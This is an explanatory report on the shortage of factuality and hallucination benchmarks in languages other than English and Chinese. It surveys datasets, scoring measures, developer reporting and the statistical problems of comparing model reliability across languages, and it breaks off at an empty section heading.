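# Factuality benchmarks beyond English and Chinese: the shortage and its effect on measured model reliability

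## What factuality benchmarks measure and what makes a language well resourced

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or claims with verified answers. Researchers give these to a language model, grade the replies, and report how often the model states facts correctly. Researchers who build benchmarks for other languages say that most existing ones are in English or Chinese. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, a paper that introduces an Arabic benchmark, write that existing datasets mostly target languages such as English and Chinese and leave widely spoken ones such as Arabic "comparatively underexplored". Ko, Jin and colleagues (2025) made the same point about Korean in *KoSimpleQA*.

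Both teams were introducing a new dataset, and papers that do so usually begin by claiming a gap, so their statements don't establish how large the gap is. If they are right, though, a model's published reliability figure mostly reflects its performance in English, and someone who uses the model in Hausa or Bengali has little evidence of how reliable it is in that language. Whether models are less reliable in such languages is a separate question from whether current measurements could detect it if they were.

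A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Alansari and Luqman follow the common division into factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which lack support in the text the user supplied, even if they happen to be true. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a news report about Lagos and the model adds the correct year of Nigeria's independence, which the report never mentions, the summary is unfaithful but contains no factual error. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also count departures from the user's instructions as faithfulness errors. The benchmarks described below supply no source text, so they mostly test for factual errors, and in particular test what a model has retained from its training.

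### Short questions and popular misconceptions

Later datasets mainly copy two designs. The first is the short question with one answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 English questions from OpenAI. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. The question writers had to find facts with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and to link a supporting web page. They tried each question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed.

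Another language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that hedges by naming two footballers is marked incorrect, even if one of them is the right answer.

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their questions were flawed, but Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found incorrect labels, lopsided topics and redundant questions, and filtered the set down to 1,000. If OpenAI's benchmark needed this cleaning, a smaller team's first dataset in another language probably needs it too. Wikipedia supports the answers to about 3,500 of the original 4,326 questions, so a team building a similar benchmark needs a large encyclopedia in its own language, or a good substitute.

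*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the three marks but made its questions differently. A language model generated 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia and similar texts. The team discarded questions that four strong models could all answer, ran automatic checks on the rest, and had two people verify each remaining pair, with a third to settle disagreements. About 3,000 pairs remained. The ranking of models differed from the English one. OpenAI's o1-preview led overall, but on questions about Chinese culture its F-score (a combined measure explained below) was 45.7, against 61.8 for the Chinese model Doubao-pro-32k.

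GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the English questions correctly and 59.3% of the Chinese ones, but these scores don't show that it knows more in Chinese. The two tests ask different questions, and each team set the difficulty against its own panel of models. The English team used OpenAI's models, while the Chinese team used a mixture of American and Chinese ones. Ko and colleagues did the same for Korean, using SimpleQA's categories and grades but another panel.

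The second design tests for popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 English questions that some people answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest version of GPT-3 generated the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods because the training text makes them likely. A model that learns the text better can therefore do worse on these questions. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

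*Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced HalluQA, the Chinese counterpart, which has 244 misleading questions and 206 plain knowledge questions. One of the misleading questions is what kind of tree grows on the Moon. Chinese legend puts an osmanthus there, but the correct answer is that nobody has found plants on the Moon. The question can mislead a model only if the model's training text contains the legend. It would probably be easy in Icelandic, and a translated test would still lack the Icelandic superstitions that might mislead a model.

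TruthfulQA and HalluQA look alike but score refusals in opposite ways. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that always answers "No comment" gets a perfect truthfulness score. They report informativeness separately for this reason. Their best model was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Cheng and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination unless the reference answer says that the question has no answer, so the model that always answers "No comment" would score near the bottom on HalluQA. Comparing a "truthfulness" figure in one language with a "non-hallucination rate" in another therefore requires checking how each benchmark scores refusals.

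### From marks to rates

The same three marks can be turned into a score in several ways. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 36 wrong, and declines 24. Now suppose it guesses on those 24 instead and gets 6 right.

| Measure | How to compute it | Declines 24 | Guesses on all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | | 40 / 36 / 24 | 46 / 54 / 0 |
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 40% | 46% |
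| Correct given attempted | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 52.6% | 46% |
| F-score | harmonic mean of the two rows above | 45.5 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 60% | 100% |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | 4 | −8 |

The guessing model adds 18 false statements, yet its F-score goes up. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole. With *C* right answers, *A* attempts and *N* questions, the F-score is 2*C*/(*N* + *A*). One more guess raises it, on average, whenever the chance of being right exceeds *C*/(*N* + *A*), which is half the current F-score. That threshold is 22.7% in the example, but for a model with an F-score of 10%, even a guess with a 6% chance of being right raises the score on average. The F-score therefore discourages guessing least in the languages where models know least, which matters if those are the under-tested languages.

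Wei and colleagues suggest penalizing wrong answers as a remedy. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. With *p* = 9, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Terven and colleagues use an equivalent rule in which the tester sets the confidence threshold directly. The net score in the table uses *p* = 1, so answering raises the expected score when the answer is more likely right than wrong.

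The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. It doesn't measure how many such questions there are, so equal rates in two languages are poor evidence of equal reliability. It also differs from the chance that a given answer is wrong, which is 36 in 76, or 47%, for the first model above. For example, a model might get 80 questions right, get 10 wrong and decline 10 in English, but get 20 right, get 40 wrong and decline 40 in Hausa. Its hallucination rate would be 50% in both languages, but in Hausa it would make four times as many false statements, and two thirds of the answers it gave would be wrong.

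Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Wei and colleagues measured it by asking models to state a percentage with each answer, and by asking the same question 100 times to see whether the most frequent answers were also the most accurate. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, but much less often than the percentages implied. Tests by He and colleagues showed the same overconfidence in Chinese. A calibrated model could make mistakes in Bengali and still be safe to use there, because users would know from its confidence when to check.

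### Speakers and data

Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource according to how much digital text, annotated data and software exists for it, not how many people speak it. The table below gives round figures from about 2025. The web column shows each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use for training text. English makes up more than 40% of those pages.

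| Language | Speakers, including second-language | Share of Common Crawl | Wikipedia articles | Class in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | over 300 million | under 1% | over 1.2 million | 5 |
| Hindi | about 600 million | about 0.2% | over 150,000 | 4 |
| Bengali | over 250 million | about 0.1% | over 150,000 | 3 |
| Hausa | over 80 million | under 0.01% | tens of thousands | 2 |
| Icelandic | under 400,000 | a few hundredths of 1% | about 60,000 | 2 |

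Languages with more speakers don't always have more text online. Hausa has a smaller share of the web than Icelandic, despite having at least two hundred times as many speakers. Hindi has about twice as many speakers as Arabic but only a fraction as many Wikipedia articles. Article counts are a crude measure, since volunteers can use scripts to create thousands of very short articles, but the mismatch with speaker numbers is far too large to be explained by this practice.

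The last column comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* sorted some 2,500 languages into six classes by how many labelled datasets the major research catalogues held and how much unlabelled text was available, with Wikipedia pages as a proxy for the latter. Class 5, "the winners", had seven languages, including English and Mandarin. Class 0, "the left-behinds", had more than 2,000 languages with practically no data. The classes predate ChatGPT and the web-scale multilingual training sets that followed, so they are best read as a historical record, though researchers still cite them.

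Arabic is in the top class, yet Alansari and Luqman list it among the "low-resource languages" shortly after calling it "widely spoken." I think they mean that it is short of a particular resource.

 

Arabic has plenty of text but few factuality benchmarks for its number of speakers, so "under-tested" describes it more exactly than "poorly resourced". Hausa is short of both text and benchmarks.

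### A headline figure in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a prominent current reliability score. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main result is the net score from the example above, and a fourth mark, "partially correct", counts neither for nor against the model. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%.

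Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The two years' scores are not strictly comparable because the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. If the net score still follows the 2025 formula, Claude Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and had a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, so the most knowledgeable model on the list still tends to answer when it should decline. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is a very small model, and its low rate reflects how often it declines to answer rather than how much it knows.

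Jackson and colleagues list as limitations that every question is in English and that many sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. They also chose the six fields partly by their share of American wages. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists no new language among the current version's changes to the 3,000 remaining questions. It describes the wider suite that includes the test as "primarily text-based, English-language".

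The firm publishes a separate multilingual index, which covers 16 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Hausa or Icelandic. The index uses Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test with four options and about 400 questions per language. The test gives no credit for declining to answer, and random guessing would get a quarter of the answers right on average. It provides an accuracy figure for Bengali, but no hallucination rate to compare with the English one.

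## Which languages have factuality datasets, and why so few do

No one keeps a register of factuality benchmarks by language, so the best starting point is a count of benchmarks of every kind. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, screened 370,000 papers from 2021 to 2024. They used a small language model to filter out irrelevant papers by their abstracts, and people reviewed the rest. This left 2,024 papers, and three team members recorded each dataset's languages, size, task and country of origin.

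Although English benchmarks were deliberately excluded, English still appeared most often, nearly 1,000 times, presumably because so many multilingual datasets include it. Chinese, Spanish, French and German were also near the top. Of the benchmarks, 61.4% used text in its original language, 13.2% used human translations, and about 19% used machine translation, most often from Google Translate.

Five countries (China, India, Germany, Britain and the United States) produced at least 40% of the benchmarks. Only China's share grew steadily, from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024. India's place on this list seems to conflict with the claim that existing datasets are mostly in English and Chinese. Some of India's benchmarks are surely in English, since an author's country doesn't determine a dataset's language, but Hindi is also well represented in other counts.

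Wu and colleagues also estimate that all these benchmarks cost more than $11 million, based on about 110 million examples at an assumed ten cents each. Their abstract gives the cost as "tens of millions of dollars", which the calculation doesn't support. Ten cents might pay someone to label a tweet as positive or negative, but it is probably too little for a factuality question. At that price, HalluScore's 827 Arabic questions, each with a source link and a written explanation, would have cost $83.

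The audit has other limits. It covers one category of one preprint server, so it misses datasets that appeared only in a local journal or on a company's website. It counts datasets for every kind of task, most often text classification, and weights them equally regardless of quality. A set of Hausa tweets sorted by sentiment counts as much as a set of verified Hausa facts would. The audit also stops in December 2024, before most of the Arabic, Korean, Indian and Russian factuality datasets described below appeared.

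A second survey, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research India, covers fewer benchmarks in more detail. It examines 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages, and reports that 56% of the material is translated from English, whereas the earlier audit found that 61.4% of benchmarks were not translated. Most of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted. Suppose that three datasets have original questions in one language each, and a fourth is an English test translated into 20 languages. Three quarters of the datasets are original, but 20 of the 23 combinations of dataset and language are translations.

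Uppadhyay and colleagues got their 56% by counting such combinations. When they counted datasets instead, 53% were original and 35% translated. Counting combinations is a better way to find out what exists in a particular language. In the lowest of the six resource classes described above, only about 20% of combinations use original material, compared with about 40% in the highest.

Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 of the 242 datasets, while many other languages appear in only one. The survey reports that 36% of languages appear in only one, but its own count, 48 of 219, is 22%. Languages in the highest resource class are tested on a median of 14 kinds of task, while low-resource languages are usually tested on one to three. For the lowest resource class, more than half of the material is for translation and for sentiment or similar classification tasks.

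Arabic and Swahili are among the best-covered languages overall. If they have few factuality benchmarks, general neglect by dataset builders can't be the only reason.

### The datasets by language

Alansari and Luqman compare HalluScore with ten other question-answering datasets, of which seven are in English, two are in Arabic and one is in Chinese. Arabic has more datasets than Chinese by this count, even though the paper is about how far Arabic has fallen behind. But the comparison omits Chinese SimpleQA and another Chinese dataset that they mention elsewhere.

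The seven English datasets hold about 300,000 questions, compared with about 2,500 in the three Arabic ones. These totals exaggerate the gap, because more than two thirds of the English questions come with a passage to read and so don't test a model's memory. Of the two older Arabic datasets, IslamicEval covers only quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith (the recorded sayings of Muhammad), and AraHalluEval has only 200 questions.

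Two quite different datasets for Indian languages appeared within two months of each other. One, *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025), covers Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. It has 36,047 items, counting each question once per language and including mathematics, word ordering and other tasks that have little to do with facts. The three factual categories together contain about 4,000 questions per language. A language model generated these questions from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them from English into the four Indian languages. *BHRAM-IL* also defines "hallucination" more broadly than usual, to include replying in the wrong language.

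OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture, from temple architecture to food. The questions are in ten Indian languages, English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. A group of 261 Indian experts, including journalists, poets and a chess grandmaster, wrote and reviewed them. OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models failed to answer acceptably.

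Each IndQA question has its own marking scheme, which lists what a good answer should include or avoid, and a language model awards points for each item. IndQA therefore tests knowledge and reasoning, and is only partly a factuality benchmark. A model loses points for a false statement only if the expert who wrote the scheme listed it, and the score doesn't separate a wrong answer from "I don't know". OpenAI also warns against comparing scores between languages, because the questions differ.

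*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) describes two Russian datasets released with a new model from the search company Yandex. WikiWebFacts has short questions from Russian online encyclopedias and search queries. For HardMultiQA, which is more difficult, editors wrote new questions on topics people had asked the company's assistant about, including lists to complete and short passages that may contain an error. Other editors then answered the questions independently, and any disagreement led to another review.

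Four wider collections fill some of the remaining gaps. Uhura, one of the benchmarks in the Microsoft survey, includes a translation of TruthfulQA into six African languages. Poly-FEVER consists of claims that a model must judge true or false. Mu-SHROOM contains existing model answers in which annotators marked the hallucinated words, so it is better suited to testing hallucination detectors than to ranking new models. MultiLoKo, which Meta researchers released in 2025, has questions that local writers composed separately for each of its 31 languages.

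| Languages | Dataset | Year | Size | Task | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | TruthfulQA | 2021 | 817 | misconceptions | English |
| English | SimpleQA | 2024 | 4,326 | short facts | English |
| Chinese | HalluQA | 2023 | 450 | misconceptions and facts | local |
| Chinese | Chinese SimpleQA | 2024 | about 3,000 | short facts | local |
| Arabic | IslamicEval | 2025 | 1,500 | religious quotations | local |
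| Arabic | HalluScore | 2026 | 827 | misconceptions, rare facts, unanswerable questions | local, with some translated from TruthfulQA |
| Korean | KoSimpleQA | 2025 | 1,000 | short facts | local |
| Russian | WikiWebFacts and HardMultiQA | 2026 | two sets | short facts; mixed formats | local |
| Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia | BHRAM-IL | 2025 | about 4,000 factual questions per language | short facts, true or false | machine translation |
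| Ten Indian languages, including Bengali and Tamil | IndQA | 2025 | 2,278 in all, with English and Hinglish | cultural knowledge and reasoning | local |
| Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu | Uhura | 2024 | up to 817 per language | misconceptions | human translation |
| 11, including Arabic, Bengali and Hindi | Poly-FEVER | 2025 | about 78,000 claims | true or false | machine translation |
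| 14, including Arabic, Hindi, Persian and Swedish | Mu-SHROOM | 2025 | differs by language | answers with hallucinated words marked | answers generated in each language |
| 31, including Bengali, Persian, Russian and Swedish | MultiLoKo | 2025 | 500 per language | short facts | local |

Only the two SimpleQA-style datasets, for Chinese and Korean, use SimpleQA's three grades and so give hallucination rates as Artificial Analysis defines them. Some of the others could too with a different grading prompt. For example, the Alice AI Team notes that HardMultiQA can measure abstention separately from wrong answers.

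The table's only dataset for Hausa is a translation of TruthfulQA, which contains no misconceptions peculiar to northern Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin, Javanese and Bhojpuri don't appear in the table, though each has roughly 50 million speakers or more. They may still have datasets, because a small team's dataset is easy to miss, especially if the team announced it only in its own language.

### Causes with evidence, and causes without

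Papers that introduce a dataset usually explain the shortage in only a sentence or two. Some of these explanations are supported by evidence.

The best-documented reason is the cost of qualified people. For HalluScore, Alansari and Luqman collected 1,500 questions, discarded those that were ambiguous, matters of opinion or too easy, added a few more, and ended up with 827. Annotators then read about 14,000 answers from 17 models. The experts behind IndQA produced fewer than nine questions each. Terdalkar and colleagues had bilingual annotators check only about a tenth of their translations because the dataset was so large, and ran models on roughly a quarter of the questions, citing "resource constraints".

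These cases show that writing and checking questions takes a lot of skilled labour in any language, and that teams without money check less. They don't show that a verified question costs more in an under-tested language than in English. It might cost less if wages were all that mattered. Hardly anyone publishes prices, and Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 17 of their 51 benchmarks disclose anything about what annotators earned.

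A shortage of reference sources is a separate difficulty, because each question needs a document that settles the answer. The Alice AI Team had enough Russian encyclopedia articles to use only those that often came up in Yandex searches. Hausa Wikipedia has far fewer articles. Terdalkar and colleagues wrote their questions in English first, even the 1,135 that are specifically about India. But Arabic has a large Wikipedia, so a lack of sources can explain the shortage of datasets in Hausa but not in Arabic. OpenAI avoided the problem in India by relying on experts, which makes funding the constraint again.

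Where researchers live and which languages they speak also affect which languages get datasets. The five leading countries in the audit by Wu and colleagues are some evidence of this, but the clearest is a footnote in *BHRAM-IL*, where Terdalkar and colleagues explain that they chose the "union of the languages spoken by the authors". Their benchmark for India therefore includes Odia, which has perhaps 40 million speakers, but not Bengali, which has several times as many. Alansari and Luqman work at a university in Saudi Arabia, and the Russian datasets come from Russia's largest search company.

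Sub-Saharan Africa is a partial exception. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that it has the highest share of locally written material of any region, because speakers of its languages built datasets from scratch. Most of these datasets test skills other than factual accuracy. MasakhaNER, for example, tests whether a program can find the names of people and places in a text. Local researchers can evidently build datasets, but factual accuracy hasn't been their first priority.

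Funders are harder to trace than researchers, since Wu and colleagues recorded affiliations but not grants. They found that European benchmarks come mostly from universities, while China and the United States have more joint work with industry. OpenAI says it started with India because about a billion people there don't use English as their primary language and the country is ChatGPT's second largest market. A company that chose languages for these reasons would be late to cover Hausa.

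Many people suspect that academic publishing discourages building factuality datasets in more languages, since a familiar test in a new language may not seem original. I know of no study that measures this.

 

Alansari and Luqman present HalluScore as the first Arabic benchmark of its kind, and Terdalkar and colleagues know of no earlier one for Indian languages, so a first benchmark in a language is evidently publishable. A second team can't claim to be first, even though a second dataset is needed to test whether the first was any good. Developers also give these datasets little recognition, as their release documents show.

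Dataset builders clearly use cheap machine translation, but it is hard to prove that this causes the shortage of locally written datasets. A single language model translated all of *BHRAM-IL*'s factual questions into four languages, which would have taken human translators months. Some teams may translate when they would otherwise have written their own questions, which would reduce the supply of local datasets, while others would have built nothing. Uppadhyay and colleagues found the heaviest reliance on translation in Europe and East Asia, where annotators and reference works are comparatively plentiful, but these regional figures don't settle whether translation causes the shortage. The Alice AI Team rejects translation as a way to fill the gap in Russian, because the history, geography and culture that people ask about differ from country to country.

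Researchers cite morphology, the way words change form, as a cause of the shortage, but they don't test the claim. An Arabic noun can carry its article, a preposition and a possessive in one written word. Alansari and Luqman blame the shortage of benchmarks partly on this complexity, and Terdalkar and colleagues say much the same about Indian languages.

I think morphology is at most a minor cause of the shortage. It can affect grading, because a program that looks for an exact match will mark a correct answer wrong if the noun has a different ending from the one in the answer key. Human graders don't make this mistake, and HalluScore used them. Morphology also doesn't seem to explain a shortage of factuality benchmarks in particular, since Arabic appears in at least 19 of the datasets in the Microsoft survey. Yandex built a factuality benchmark for Russian, whose nouns have six cases.

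### What developers report

Developers could make up for some of the shortage by publishing results from their own tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and eight were closed. Eight of the 23 releases, or 35%, reported no multilingual dataset. Only one of the eight closed models came with a list of the languages tested. According to the survey, the releases with sparse multilingual evidence include OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok. Sarvam, an Indian model, was trained on 22 Indian languages, but its reported evaluation relies mainly on a new dataset graded by a language model.

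The three most popular multilingual tests were INCLUDE, which asks exam questions from different countries; FLORES-200, a translation test; and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Each appeared in only four of the 23 reports, and none measures how often a model states something false when it could have declined to answer. Developers almost never cited locally written sets such as AfroBench or the Indian exam benchmark MILU.

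Four releases, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported multilingual safety testing. Such testing mainly checks for harmful or toxic output, so a model can pass it while getting dates and names wrong.

The audit's five yes-or-no questions about each release didn't cover factual accuracy, so the results don't show how many developers ran a factuality test in another language. The number is probably small, given how few ran any one multilingual test. The releases named in the audit also seem to run only to early 2026, so its findings don't extend to the models that now lead the rankings.

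The best-known multilingual test is MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of an English multiple-choice exam into 14 languages. In November 2025, OpenAI called MMMLU saturated because the top models' scores were all high and nearly the same. GPT-5's high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience that month suggests that a model can do very well on exam questions and still give wrong answers when it should decline to answer, so a high MMMLU score in Bengali is weak evidence that the model is reliable in Bengali.

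### The New Delhi commitments

Several of these developers have since promised to test more widely. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an international summit on 19 February 2026 (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, 2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participating companies, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. The commitments are separate from the summit's declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted.

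Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that companies voluntarily agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. The stated aim of the testing is to make models more reliable outside English-speaking markets. Nolan mentions no list of languages, required test or deadline.

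Two months later, in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the promise as "a massive step forward" but worried that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to give independent researchers access. Both would help with factuality, because a single average over 14 languages can hide a poor result in one of them.

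The follow-up so far includes a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the commitments but covers weapons and hacking, not everyday factual accuracy. IndQA came out three months before the summit, so it can't count as a response, but OpenAI said then that it aimed to build similar benchmarks for other languages and regions. As Nolan describes the second commitment, a company could meet it with another translated exam and no factuality test.

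## What must be equal before scores in two languages can be compared

Suppose a model answers 57% of factual questions correctly in English but only 38% in Hausa. The gap could have five causes. Two have nothing to do with the model. The Hausa questions may be harder, or the grader may mark more correct Hausa answers as wrong. The other three involve the model, which may know less about the topics the Hausa questions cover, fail to produce in Hausa the facts it learned from English text, or decline to answer more often in Hausa.

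### Knowledge, access and abstention

A model can have learned a fact and still fail to give it in some languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti began, a fact from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. The model gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi, so it had evidently learned the fact, but it often gave the wrong answer in Hebrew.

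A score alone can't show whether a model never learned the facts or can't produce them in the language of the question. If we ignore lucky guesses, the share of right answers is the share of facts the model has learned in any language, multiplied by the share of those it can produce in the language of the question. A model that has learned 40% of the facts and can produce 95% of them in Hausa scores 38%. So does a model that has learned 76% and can produce half of them. The first model needs more text about the subject, while the second already has most of the facts. Both fail on 62 questions in 100, and the more often a model abstains on those questions, the fewer false statements reach users.

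Asking each question in two languages can help show whether a model lacks a fact or can't retrieve it in one of them. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages and pairs each with an English translation. A model that answers correctly only in English probably has the fact but can't retrieve it in the local language, while a model that fails in both may never have learned it.

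Guessing makes these categories harder to tell apart. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing and guesses independently in each language will be right in exactly one of the two languages 37.5% of the time, and each of those cases would look like a problem of access. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat a fact as missing only when their whole group of models does no better than chance in both languages. They also measure how often a model answers regional questions correctly only in English, then subtract the corresponding rate for questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as pure mathematics. General trouble with the language should affect both kinds of question, so the difference measures a loss specific to regional knowledge.

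Another approach is to give the model the facts. da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave models the same article in different languages and kept the question, the prompt and the reference answer the same. The models always replied in English, so the language of the reply couldn't affect the grading. This design isolates reading comprehension well, but it doesn't work for a factuality benchmark, which tests what a model remembers.

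da Silva and Eicher also warn about earlier exposure to test questions. SimpleQA has been public in English since 2024. If a model has seen its answers during training, its English score will be too high, and a new Hausa test will make the model look worse by comparison.

### Invariance and differential item functioning

Educational testers met the same problem when they translated school exams. They look for measurement invariance, which holds when two test takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993) defined it as *F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*), where *F* is the probability distribution of the score *X*, *ξ* is the ability and *g* is the group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this definition to language models. In the Hausa example, the groups are the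 two languages.

The same question can be easier in one language than in another. "Which country's parliament is the Althing?" tests a fact about Iceland when asked in English, but in Icelandic the language of the question nearly gives away the answer. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

To check whether a question is equally hard for two groups of people, testers compare test takers of equal ability from each group. That is hard to do with language models, because the same models take both versions and the language itself may change their ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses a standard statistical model in which the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*)), where *θ* is ability and *b* is the question's difficulty.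 The chance depends only on the difference between *θ* and *b*, so if a language model's chance falls from 50% in English to 27% in Swahili, its ability may have dropped by one unit or the questions may have become one unit harder. Both explanations fit the results equally well, however many questions and models researchers add.

Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors to put English and foreign difficulty estimates on a common scale. They then compared the other questions on that scale. In the two translated tests they studied, a third to a half of these questions had shifted in difficulty relative to English. A benchmark team could use this method to find such questions and retranslate or drop them, but the method can't detect a change that makes every question harder, anchors included, because that change would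 register as lower ability.

Some comparisons need less than full invariance. Under metric invariance, scores rise with ability at the same rate in both languages but may start from different levels. A developer could then compare how much a new model improved in English and in Hausa, but could not tell whether it is equally good in both.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compared the political positions of ten pairs of models, and four or five of the ten rankings reversed when the questionnaire was in Spanish or French instead of English. Factuality rankings are probably more stable because factual questions, unlike political ones, have correct answers. *Lost in Translation* (2026) adds a check for bias scores, which is to measure how much they vary within a single language. A factuality team could do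 the same by rewording its English questions and running the test again. If rewording alone moves the score by three points, a three-point gap between English and Hausa is little evidence that the model is less reliable in one of them.

### Grader error

Suppose that the questions are perfectly matched and that 20% of the model's answers are wrong in both languages. In English, the grader catches 90% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of right ones (its specificity). In the other language it catches 70% and passes 85%. The observed error rates are then:

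- English: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%
- Other language: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 26%

The model looks four points worse in the other language, and the whole gap comes from the grader. It isn't safe to assume that a weaker grader always exaggerates errors, though. With the same two graders, the effect depends on the true rate:

| True error rate in both languages | Observed in English | Observed in the other language |
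|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 18% |
| 20% | 22% | 26% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% |

Both graders' errors move the observed rate towards 33%, and the weaker grader's errors move it further. If the true rates were 20% in English and 60% in the other language, the test would show 22% and 48%, understating the gap by more than a third. Poor grading could therefore make models look better than they are in the languages where they perform worst.

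Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English this gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%. For the other language it gives (0.26 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 20%, so the false gap disappears. Lee and colleagues correct accuracy rather than error, so in their version sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader passes. The formula covers two marks, right and wrong, so a test that also allows "not attempted" needs an extended version or a separate count of declined answers.

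The correction works only with the grader's sensitivity and specificity in the language being tested. To estimate them, people who read that language have to mark a sample of answers by hand. Reusing the English figures would save that work, but in this example it turns the observed 26% into 24.7% and widens the false gap from 4 points to 4.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed figures do more damage as the formula's denominator shrinks, so borrowing does the most harm when the grader is weak. Fiedler studied borrowing between models rather than languages, but the algebra is the same. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) found model graders especially inconsistent in low-resource languages, which is a reason to expect their figures to differ from the English ones.

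### Sampling error

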